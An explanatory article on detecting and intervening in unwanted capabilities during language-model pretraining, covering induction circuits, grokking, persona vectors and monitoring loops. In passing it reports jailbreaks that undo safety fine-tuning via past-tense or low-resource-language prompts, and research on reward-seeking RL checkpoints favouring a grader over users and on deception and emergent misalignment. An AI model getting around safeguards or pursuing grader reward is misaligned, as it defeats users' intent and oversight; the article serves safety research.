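# Intervening during pretraining when an unwanted capability or circuit begins to form

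## What happens during pretraining and where an intervention would fit

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a large language model. A neural network processes a very large body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts what comes next better. Shorter stages of training then turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. These later stages build on abilities the model already has, some of which a developer may not want. The usual example is knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

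Developers mostly deal with unwanted capabilities after pretraining. To intervene during pretraining, a developer would examine copies of the model from different points in the run, look for signs that an unwanted capability or the internal machinery behind it has begun to form, and change the run while it is still going. A capability here means something the model can do given a suitable prompt or a little fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), whether or not it does so by default.

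### A pretraining run

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come, and the loss on a text of T tokens is the average:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gives a probability of one in a hundred. In each training step, the software computes this loss on a batch of text and works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The optimizer, or update rule, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The run repeats these steps until it has used its token budget, the amount of text the developer set aside.

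*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run in unusual detail. In the initial pretraining phase, the Allen Institute for AI trained a model with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about nine and a half days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and another 35 days on 1,024. Midtraining on text chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, followed by a stage that let the model handle longer documents, took about two and a half days in total. Post-training, which covers fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, took about nine. The whole process lasted about 56 days, almost four-fifths of which went to the initial pretraining phase, and cost $2.75 million, assuming a price of $2 per GPU per hour.

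At intervals during a run, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state. Checkpoints are normally used to resume training after a crash. A developer intervening early could also examine them for evidence of what is forming, then return the run to one of them. Few developers publish their checkpoints, but Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs, along with the training data, so outsiders can study how the model developed.

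### Smooth loss, abrupt abilities

The average loss usually falls fast at first and then more and more slowly, in a curve with few visible features. But a model may fail at a particular task for a long time and then begin to succeed within a short stretch of training.

Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the loss curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so learning arithmetic, for example, would produce only a microscopic change in it. If an ability matters for one token in ten thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the average falls by 0.0003, which nobody would notice.

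Many sudden changes can also add up to a smooth loss curve if they happen at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tested this by splitting the loss by individual example and by direction of movement in the space of weights. They then grouped the examples whose loss changed together. For a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. It identified the skill of carrying a digit only when the loss was also split by direction.

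A test that accepts only an exactly correct answer can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. If an answer has ten tokens and all must be right, raising per-token accuracy from 70 to 95 percent raises the score from about 3 to about 60 percent. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some reported cases but reject it as a general account, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations.

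A model's behavior can change abruptly even if some of the components behind it change gradually. Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained models on synthetic data while holding chosen internal values fixed throughout, and traced one well-known abrupt change to three interacting subcircuits. Barez and colleagues interpret that study as showing gradual growth in many individual components, which together produced the abrupt change. This is the main reason to hope for early warning, because measurements of the components might change before the behavior does, whereas the loss curve alone would give a developer very little warning.

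### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every token position, and each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which layers communicate. Layers write to it through attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position.

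At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position and the more of its value it copies into the current one.

A circuit is a set of such components, together with the connections between them, that jointly carry out some identifiable computation. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has occurred before. Take the sequence

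A B C A B ?

where each letter stands for any token at all. The reasonable guess is C, because C followed B the first time. Two heads in different layers produce it.

The first is a previous-token head in an early layer. It copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at C also contains information about B. The second is the induction head, in a later layer. At the final B, its query encodes B, while its key at each position encodes the preceding token. The query therefore best matches the key at C, so the head attends there, copies C and raises the model's score for C as the next token.

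Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as a key shifted by one token. In a standard transformer, the circuit needs two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, and in their experiments induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers. The circuit works whatever tokens A, B and C are, even on nonsense, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads by feeding the model a random sequence of tokens and repeating it. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and makes that token more likely as the next prediction (copying).

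Induction heads sometimes worsen the model's predictions in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After induction heads formed, the model became better at completing "Dursley", a name that recurs, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley".

The evidence that induction heads explain a model's use of earlier context is stronger for small models than for large ones. In small models made only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads one at a time and found that almost all of the model's ability to use earlier context came from them. They did not run this test on their largest models and relied mainly on correlation instead. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behavior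 it is meant to explain, so a capability could survive the loss of its main circuit. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only the choice of a single token, while the behaviors a developer might want to prevent, such as planning a cyberattack, require long sequences of tokens.

### Before, during or after the run

Before the run, the developer's main tool is removing text that teaches the unwanted capability from the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues have done this for proxies of biological-weapons knowledge in models with 6.9 billion weights. The developer must decide what to remove before seeing any evidence from the run, and must know which text matters, which Barez and colleagues list as an open problem.

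After the run, the options include fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge. At this stage the developer has a finished pretrained model to test and more room to experiment. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, which they could not have done with 44 days of pretraining. The drawback is that the model may retain the unwanted knowledge. According to Barez and colleagues, unlearning can suppress a behavior while leaving intact what the model knows.

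During the run, a developer could change the data mixture, return to an earlier checkpoint, penalize a particular internal structure or restrict which weights certain data may update. The evidence for intervening would come from the model being trained. The drawbacks are delay and discarded work. At the rate Ettinger and colleagues use, 1,024 GPUs cost about $49,000 a day, so discarding a week of training would cost about $344,000, and more for a larger run.

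These periods are not always clearly separated. Olmo 3's midtraining data included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so some of what looks like post-training behavior may begin earlier. Midtraining might also be a convenient time for a check, because the developer is already changing the data and comparing candidate mixtures.

### The dispute over fixing it afterwards

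Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against leaving every correction until after a model has been trained. They call this habit "fix it in post", a phrase from film production. Their evidence from language models is that safety fine-tuning breaks easily. Further fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it, and users can get around it by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

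They also give two examples from image software. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. Google Photos labeled Black users as apes, and after years of failed repairs Google switched off its recognition of primates. Neither change fixed the underlying fault. But neither company was using safety fine-tuning, the method language-model developers now rely on, so these examples illustrate the habit of working around a fault better than they test that method.

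Biderman and colleagues instead want a science of training that would let developers first predict a model's properties before the run ends, then intervene when the run is heading toward a bad outcome, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. For example, a developer who saw a model beginning to memorize private text could adjust the data before the memorization became established. They cite earlier work in which partly trained checkpoints were better predictors of a model's memorization than smaller, fully trained models, though they concede that predicting which passages a model will memorize remains unsolved.

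The paper also describes the opposing view, which it calls safety pragmatism and which puts reducing immediate harm first. On this view, companies are already releasing models, post-training can make them less harmful now, and waiting for a deeper understanding of training is impractical. Biderman and colleagues call the concern legitimate and agree that short-term measures are often necessary. But they argue that recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) result from the habit of patching itself, and that a science of training would supplement existing safeguards.

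The pragmatists have the stronger argument on readiness. Fine-tuning is brittle, but that does not show that a change made earlier would last, and one of the paper's open problems suggests how hard earlier control can be. Suppose a developer wants an image model to draw women in a given profession at the rate found in US labor statistics. Matching that rate in the training data does not achieve this, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no current training method does. Still, the two positions are compatible in practice. A developer can keep its refusal training and also inspect checkpoints, provided the inspection produces information it can act on.

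### A loop for acting during the run

Barez and colleagues set out what acting on a live run would involve, in four steps:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at successive checkpoints. It can be a score for one capability or a measurement of the model's internals.
2. Define in advance the range in which that quantity may move, and the response if it leaves the range.
3. Intervene when it does. The developer might change or filter the data, alter the architecture, add a penalty to the loss, or go back to a checkpoint from before the breach and resume under the new conditions.
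4. Re-evaluate the model, to verify that the capability is suppressed and does not return as training continues.

The induction circuit can stand in for an unwanted one, although it is useful and no developer would block it. To monitor it, the developer would run the repeated-random-token test on each checkpoint and record every head's prefix-matching score. They would set a ceiling for the score beforehand, because after weeks of computing they would have good reasons to raise it. If a score exceeded the ceiling and the developer intervened, they would then test whether the model could still continue repeated sequences, perhaps using other heads. They would have little time to act, since Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form over a window of roughly 2.5 billion tokens, and a run at Olmo 3's pace processes that many tokens in under an hour.

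Barez and colleagues report that no published system runs this whole loop at scale. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, and the following sections cover these in order, then consider whether a developer could use the loop in practice. The survey's closest example to a complete loop comes from fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues track a model's movement along an internal direction that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and steer the model during training so that it acquires less of the trait.

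Knowing what to measure is also difficult during pretraining. In nearly all the evidence for early warning, researchers began with a finished mechanism, used it to work out what to measure, and then looked back through saved checkpoints. A developer in the middle of a run has no finished mechanism, and would have to work out what to measure from an earlier or smaller model and hope that the same measurement works on the current one.

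## Choosing what to watch for

Before the run starts, a developer has to decide what to measure, which depends on what they are worried about. The target may be hazardous knowledge (about pathogens, say), a skill such as exploiting software, a disposition such as a tendency to deceive users, or an internal circuit. Some of these are much easier to measure in a half-trained model than others. Researchers have found a precursor, an internal structure that forms before the capability it supports, in only a few cases.

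### Four kinds of target

Hazardous knowledge is the easiest to test. At each checkpoint the developer can ask multiple-choice questions and record the probability the model gives to the right answer, or measure the loss on specialist papers kept out of the corpus. Published work describes no internal signal that appears before a model learns a body of facts. The closest substitute for a warning is a partial score, because a model learning a field should improve on some questions before it can answer most of them.

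Skills are harder to watch for, because a real exploit takes many steps and a pretraining checkpoint is bad at following instructions. Even tests with short answers can fail. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considered a question-answering test of social bias, but early checkpoints often failed to give any valid answer, even after five worked examples. A developer can instead measure the loss on correct solutions written by people, or lightly fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint before testing it, which takes more compute. Precursors exist for a few simple skills. For example, Biderman and colleagues cite work in which internal syntactic structure led models to acquire grammatical rules. Nobody has shown a comparable precursor for the skill of finding software vulnerabilities.

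For dispositions, the developer can compare probabilities without asking the model to write anything. Yahia and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and counted how often the model favored the stereotype. The developer can also use a persona vector, an internal direction of the kind that Chen and colleagues tracked during fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 continue stories about a character who meant harm and about a harmless one. They subtracted the average activations for the harmless character from those for the harmful one. Adding this vector to the residual stream made the model's text more malicious. This method measures whether a model can portray a trait, not whether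 it tends to act on it, and nobody has shown that it predicts deception by the finished assistant.

A mechanism can be measured directly once someone has worked out how it operates, as the prefix-matching score does for induction heads. Biderman and colleagues report that Tigges and colleagues found high-level mechanisms to be consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, while individual components were less consistent. It is therefore safer to define the target by function ("any head that scores above this value") than by a head's position in the network.

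### How the metric creates or removes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, raised their objection to exact-answer tests while comparing models of different sizes, but the arithmetic is the same for successive checkpoints of one model. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each of them right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is

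exact match ≈ pᴸ

and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Each row adds 0.05 to per-token accuracy and removes half a wrong token on average, but exact match gains 9 percentage points on the first step and 25 on the last. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real errors are not independent, but GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores roughly followed the predicted shape.

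Small tests exaggerate the effect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.60, exact match is about 0.006, so a model would more likely than not score zero on a hundred questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, every GPT-3 model they tested did arithmetic better than chance. They also examined the abilities that another researcher had labeled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92 percent of them appeared under one of two metrics, either exact string match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability.

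Metrics with partial credit have faults too. They can produce a smooth curve that tracks something the developer doesn't care about. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task.

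Some jumps remain under other metrics. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes three text-generation tasks on which improvement still looks abrupt under scores that reward similarity to a reference answer. That evidence is fairly weak because one of those scores is ROUGE, and Schaeffer and colleagues list a version of ROUGE among the nonlinear or discontinuous metrics.

The better evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which follows checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the Brier score (the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer), and the probability of the correct option all began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. But the improvement may partly come from learning to handle the multiple-choice format rather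 than learning the subjects. Induction heads are a clearer example, because the prefix-matching score is continuous and still rises within a short window.

If a jump comes only from the metric, a developer can get early warning of it by recording per-token probabilities, which takes almost no extra work. If the jump persists under a continuous metric, the developer has to rely on internal measurements instead.

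### Parts shared with wanted abilities

A circuit that supports an unwanted ability may also support many wanted ones. The induction circuit is an example. Much of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the text in the prompt, depends on it, at least in small models. A model could use induction heads to repeat a function name in an exploit or an ingredient in a recipe, so suppressing the circuit would damage both abilities. An alarm triggered by the circuit wouldn't be useful either, because the circuit forms in ordinary language models whether or not they learn to write exploits.

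Persona vectors have the same problem. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working "evil" direction within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining, and its effect leveled off by about 12 billion tokens. They found the same general pattern in Apertus, a multilingual model trained on different data. An alarm triggered by the appearance of this direction would probably go off near the start of any run on ordinary web text, since models presumably need a representation like it to write a convincing villain or recognize cruelty.

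With social bias, the overlap may lie in what the model learns from the data. Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly the words in their test sentences were associated in the training corpora. Models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when its words were more strongly associated in the corpus. This correlation was absent at the start of training, became consistently significant from step 2,000, and grew over the same period as general language ability. They suggest that a model acquires stereotypes through the same word statistics that make it fluent. They did not identify a shared circuit, but if they are right, a developer could not block the bias simply by slowing whatever the model is learning at that point.

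### The stage at which they arise

A pretraining monitor can catch only what forms during pretraining, and social bias appears to form then. Across more than 780 checkpoints from several model families, Yahia and colleagues found that bias rose early and then changed little overall through midtraining and post-training. In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, bias rose most sharply within the first 7 percent of pretraining. They conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining, but this goes somewhat beyond their evidence because they followed models through standard post-training and did not test whether methods designed to remove bias would work after pretraining.

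The evidence from persona vectors is more mixed. Directions taken from early checkpoints still steered the finished Olmo 3 assistant, so post-training had not replaced the representations formed in pretraining. But the traits emerged at different times, and humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Later training also changed how readily the model expressed traits. The steering effect of the evil and sycophantic directions fell mainly during direct preference optimization, a post-training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

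Other traits develop later. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations of its own answers help in predicting its behavior. In Olmo 3, this benefit stayed flat or declined between the end of initial pretraining and the final base model, a period that includes midtraining, and then rose through post-training. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, also develops after pretraining. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), open-source models typically developed it after learning 75 to 100 percent of the fine-tuning task. A developer could still use checkpoints to stop the fine-tuning early, but monitoring only during pretraining would end too soon to detect the problem.

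Reinforcement learning (RL) complicates things further. In RL, the model produces several attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how a behavior's weight grows with each batch:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the fraction of attempts that show the behavior, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behavior present in 10 percent of attempts gets ten times the push of an equally rewarded one present in 1 percent, and a behavior that never occurs gets none. A related equation, with the constant fitted on a single run, predicted gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, though this tested predictions of reward, not of individual dispositions.

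*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy simulation to show that a trait can spread without being rewarded itself, merely because it is correlated with whatever earns the reward. The trait could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it. Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since developed trait selection decomposition, a formal account that expresses the training pressures making a trait more or less common as measurable quantities, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They checked it across several RL pipelines. If the account holds up, a developer could estimate which existing traits a planned RL stage would amplify.

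This makes the model's habits before RL important. Geodesic, a research group, uses the term "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" for the properties a model carries from pretraining, midtraining and early fine-tuning into heavy RL. Its *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer effects in which initial tendencies grow. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives an example from a game in which a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. Where the untrained agent seldom switched to the hammer, RL reduced the already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

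A low starting rate doesn't guarantee safety. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking (pursuing whatever earns reward instead of the intended task) can become dominant from a very low starting probability if the RL tasks are diverse enough. RL may also combine skills that look harmless separately. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) argues that RL builds new strategies out of simpler skills, based on a study of an artificial grammar with a known pretraining distribution. A pretraining monitor might therefore detect the simpler skills but miss the strategy that RL later builds from them.

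Direct evidence about reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that the grader favored one thing and users or developers wanted another, and later checkpoints were more likely to do what the grader favored. vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the particular RL training, whose effects cannot be measured during pretraining.

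Pretraining is a reasonable place to watch for hazardous knowledge and for the building blocks of skills. For dispositions such as deception, a pretraining checkpoint gives at most a starting rate, which the developer would have to measure again just before and during RL.

### What to write down before the run

The record needs four entries: the target, the metric, the acceptable range and the response to a breach. The target entry should describe the forbidden knowledge narrowly and list neighboring subjects the model should retain, so that a test can cover both. For example, if a developer wants to keep a model from learning methods for making pathogens more dangerous, "biology" would be far too broad a target, since the developer presumably wants the model to learn ordinary virology.

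The metric entry should fix the questions, the prompt format, the scoring rule and the checkpoints to test. It should also name the test that decides when two disagree. When the developers of one set of models removed Reddit from the training data, Yahia and colleagues found that race bias moved in opposite directions on two standard benchmarks. For the pathogen example, the developer might record the probability of the correct answer as an early signal and use accuracy to decide whether a breach has occurred. (A forecast that someone will later score needs an equally exact definition of the event.)

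Setting the range requires knowing roughly how much the metric varies by chance. A model that guesses at random on 1,000 four-option questions will average 25 percent but exceed 27 percent about 7 percent of the time, so a limit of 27 would be too tight. Differences between runs can be larger. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data. The models' overall scores on one bias test spanned about 4 percentage points, but those for bias about physical appearance spanned more than 19. A range based on a single reference run could easily be wrong by that much. A developer that has published capability thresholds would also need to set the limit low enough to leave time to act before the model reaches them.

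The response entry should specify who decides, how quickly, and whether training continues in the meantime. In the pathogen example, the developer could pause the run and repeat the test with a second set of questions. If the result held, the developer would return to the last checkpoint within the range and remove the relevant text before resuming. The entry should also cover what to do if the second test doesn't confirm the first.

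## Circuits that form before the behavior they support

Measurements inside a model can give early warning of a behavior only if something inside the model changes first. Researchers have found such earlier changes in small networks learning arithmetic, grammar, copying and factual recall. The gap between the internal change and the behavior ranges from thousands of training steps to an interval too short to measure with the saved checkpoints.

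### Modular addition

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and soon answered all of these correctly, but it kept failing on the remaining pairs for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

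From the weights of the finished network they worked out how it adds. It turns each number into angles, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113

Every cosine peaks at the correct answer, but at wrong answers the cosines are out of phase and largely cancel. This network used five frequencies k. Removing any one of them from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it.

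Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far the circuit had developed at earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when the output contains only the five frequencies, and it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

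Memorization lasted until about epoch 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. By that time the addition circuit was largely in place, and weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero during training, was removing the memorized answers that had interfered with it.

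The long gap between the circuit forming and the behavior appearing depends on conditions unlike those of ordinary pretraining. The network trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training data, the training and test losses fell together. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network did not grok. A language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so memorized answers are less likely to hide a finished circuit for so long.

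### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for a similar order in BERT, an older kind of language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They trained the 12-layer base version on books and English Wikipedia three times, each with a different random seed.

Their internal measurement was how well attention matched grammar. In "The old dog chased a cat", for instance, "old" depends on "dog" and "cat" depends on "chased". For each word and each attention head, they took the other word with the strongest attention, in either direction, as that head's guess at the word it depends on. They then chose the best head for each type of grammatical relation and calculated the fraction of correct guesses, called the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), on 1,000 newspaper articles.

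They measured behavior with BLiMP, a benchmark of nearly identical sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. To score a sentence with BERT, they hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities the model gave the hidden tokens. Random guessing would get 50 percent of pairs right.

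To date a sudden change in either score, they looked for the sharpest upward bend in its curve f, which is the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

In all three runs, the training loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS spiked at the start of this drop and then leveled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise faster after the spike, while the loss was still falling. The gap between the two changes was therefore less than 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens at the batch size used. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous metrics, and a separate set of BERT runs developed similarly.

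Suppressing this kind of attention throughout training also prevented the jump in BLiMP, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone that grammar depends on it. However, UAS did not correlate with the models' abilities across random seeds. A developer might be able to use a spike in UAS to predict that grammar is about to improve, but not how good it will become.

The formula also needs a measurement taken Δ steps later. Chen and colleagues use a Δ of 5,000 as an example, and at that value a developer would learn of the spike 5,000 steps late, about halfway through the drop in loss. A live monitor would have to use a fixed threshold instead.

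### Copying repeated text

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose to roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. At that difference, the typical probability given to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. In their small models, the change came earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens.

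Induction heads formed in the same window as the change in behavior, so a high prefix-matching score would have given a developer little or no warning of it. The previous-token head is a better candidate for an early warning sign, because the induction head needs its output.

Olsson and colleagues tested this dependence by altering the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head could blend the key at position j with the key just before it:

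kⱼ′ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The blend supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to copy forward. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they normally never do, and two-layer models developed it earlier than unmodified ones. This suggests that models normally can't copy until the previous-token head has formed.

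The researchers made the change only in models with one or two layers. For larger models, they mention another possible explanation, that the window is when models learn to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for the previous-token head in public checkpoints, starting with five sets from Pythia, a family of open models. Howe recorded the highest previous-token score in the early layers, the highest induction score of any head, and the models' advantage in predicting repeated random sequences. At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the induction score was only 0.019. The induction score rose to 0.93 by the next checkpoint.

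Howe then fixed the criteria and applied them to two generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute's earlier open models. The precursor counted as present at a score of 0.10, and copying as present at an advantage of 2 nats. All three families had a checkpoint with the precursor but not the capability:

| Family | Tokens at that checkpoint | Previous-token score | Copying advantage (nats) | Tokens when copying was present |
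|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | about 2.1 billion |
| OLMo-1 | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

These figures establish the order but not the exact gap, since OLMo-2 could have begun copying at any point between 1 billion and 21 billion tokens. Even a gap of 20 billion tokens would last only about four hours at the average pace of the Olmo 3 run.

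The five sets of Pythia checkpoints are also not fully independent evidence, because the models all used the same batch size and context length and began copying at about the same point. To test whether the precursor could forecast when individual runs would begin copying, Howe had to train many small models that differed only in their seeds.

Howe also compared the previous-token score with a simple alarm based on the training loss, choosing the best loss threshold in hindsight. The previous-token score gave the earlier alarm in four of the five Pythia sets. But the loss did better than Howe had predicted, so a developer should check that an internal measurement adds information beyond the loss curve.

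### Recalling facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million weights on synthetic biographies. Each imaginary person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested the model on each person using sentence templates it had never seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

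The model first learned how often each attribute value occurred. There were 100 possible university majors, so a model that has learned the list but nothing about the individual predicts the major with a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. The average loss over all six attributes soon reached the level of such a model and plateaued. The model began to learn which attributes belonged to which person only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

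To recall an attribute, the model has to carry information from the person's name to the position just before the answer. Early in training it attended mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, and its attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues think this explains the delay, because until attention connects the answer to the name, the training signal spreads over irrelevant words and does little to store the fact.

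To test this, they saved checkpoints of a reference model and trained a new model from the same initial weights. They replaced the new model's attention patterns with those of one reference checkpoint for the whole run. The new model generally learned faster when the patterns came from later in the reference model's plateau, and it had no plateau when they came from after that point. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model because they directed the new model away from the names.

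This is better evidence than matching timing alone, because the researchers changed the attention and observed the effect on learning. But most of the experiments used a single seed, and attention to a name does not show what information a head moves.

The recall circuit is the closest known thing to an early signal for factual knowledge, but it isn't specific to a subject. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, its attention patterns hardly changed, and the main changes appeared to be in the layers that store the facts. If larger models behave the same way, a developer worried about knowledge of pathogens would see recall circuits form early in the run, and the model could later use those circuits to learn dangerous facts without any new warning.

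### Cases that complicate the order

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined about ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Xu recorded when each model first had a set number of induction heads, of heads that attend to the previous token, and of heads that attend to the current token. Pythia reached all three milestones at the same checkpoint, at about 6 billion tokens. In OLMo 1B, induction heads came first, at 23 billion tokens, and previous-token heads last, at 117 billion.

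The OLMo result looks like the reverse of Howe's, possibly because Xu required 30 previous-token heads but only three induction heads. One previous-token head can be enough for an induction circuit, so Xu's figure for previous-token heads indicates when they became widespread, which could be long after the precursor formed.

In Pythia, induction heads seem to form just as the model reaches the milestone, at least partly because the chosen checkpoints jumped from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens. Xu separately checked the model at about 2.1 billion tokens and found a head whose attention to the induction target was 125 times the baseline. The threshold for an induction head was 50 times, so at least one had formed well before the milestone.

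Circuits also change after they form. Xu screened every head at every checkpoint and found that the heads in the first and final induction circuits overlapped by only about a third. In OLMoE, the scores of the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times by the end of training. Howe found that the highest induction score in the smallest Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Tracing only the final heads backward would miss those that dropped out, and monitoring a fixed list of heads could miss their replacements.

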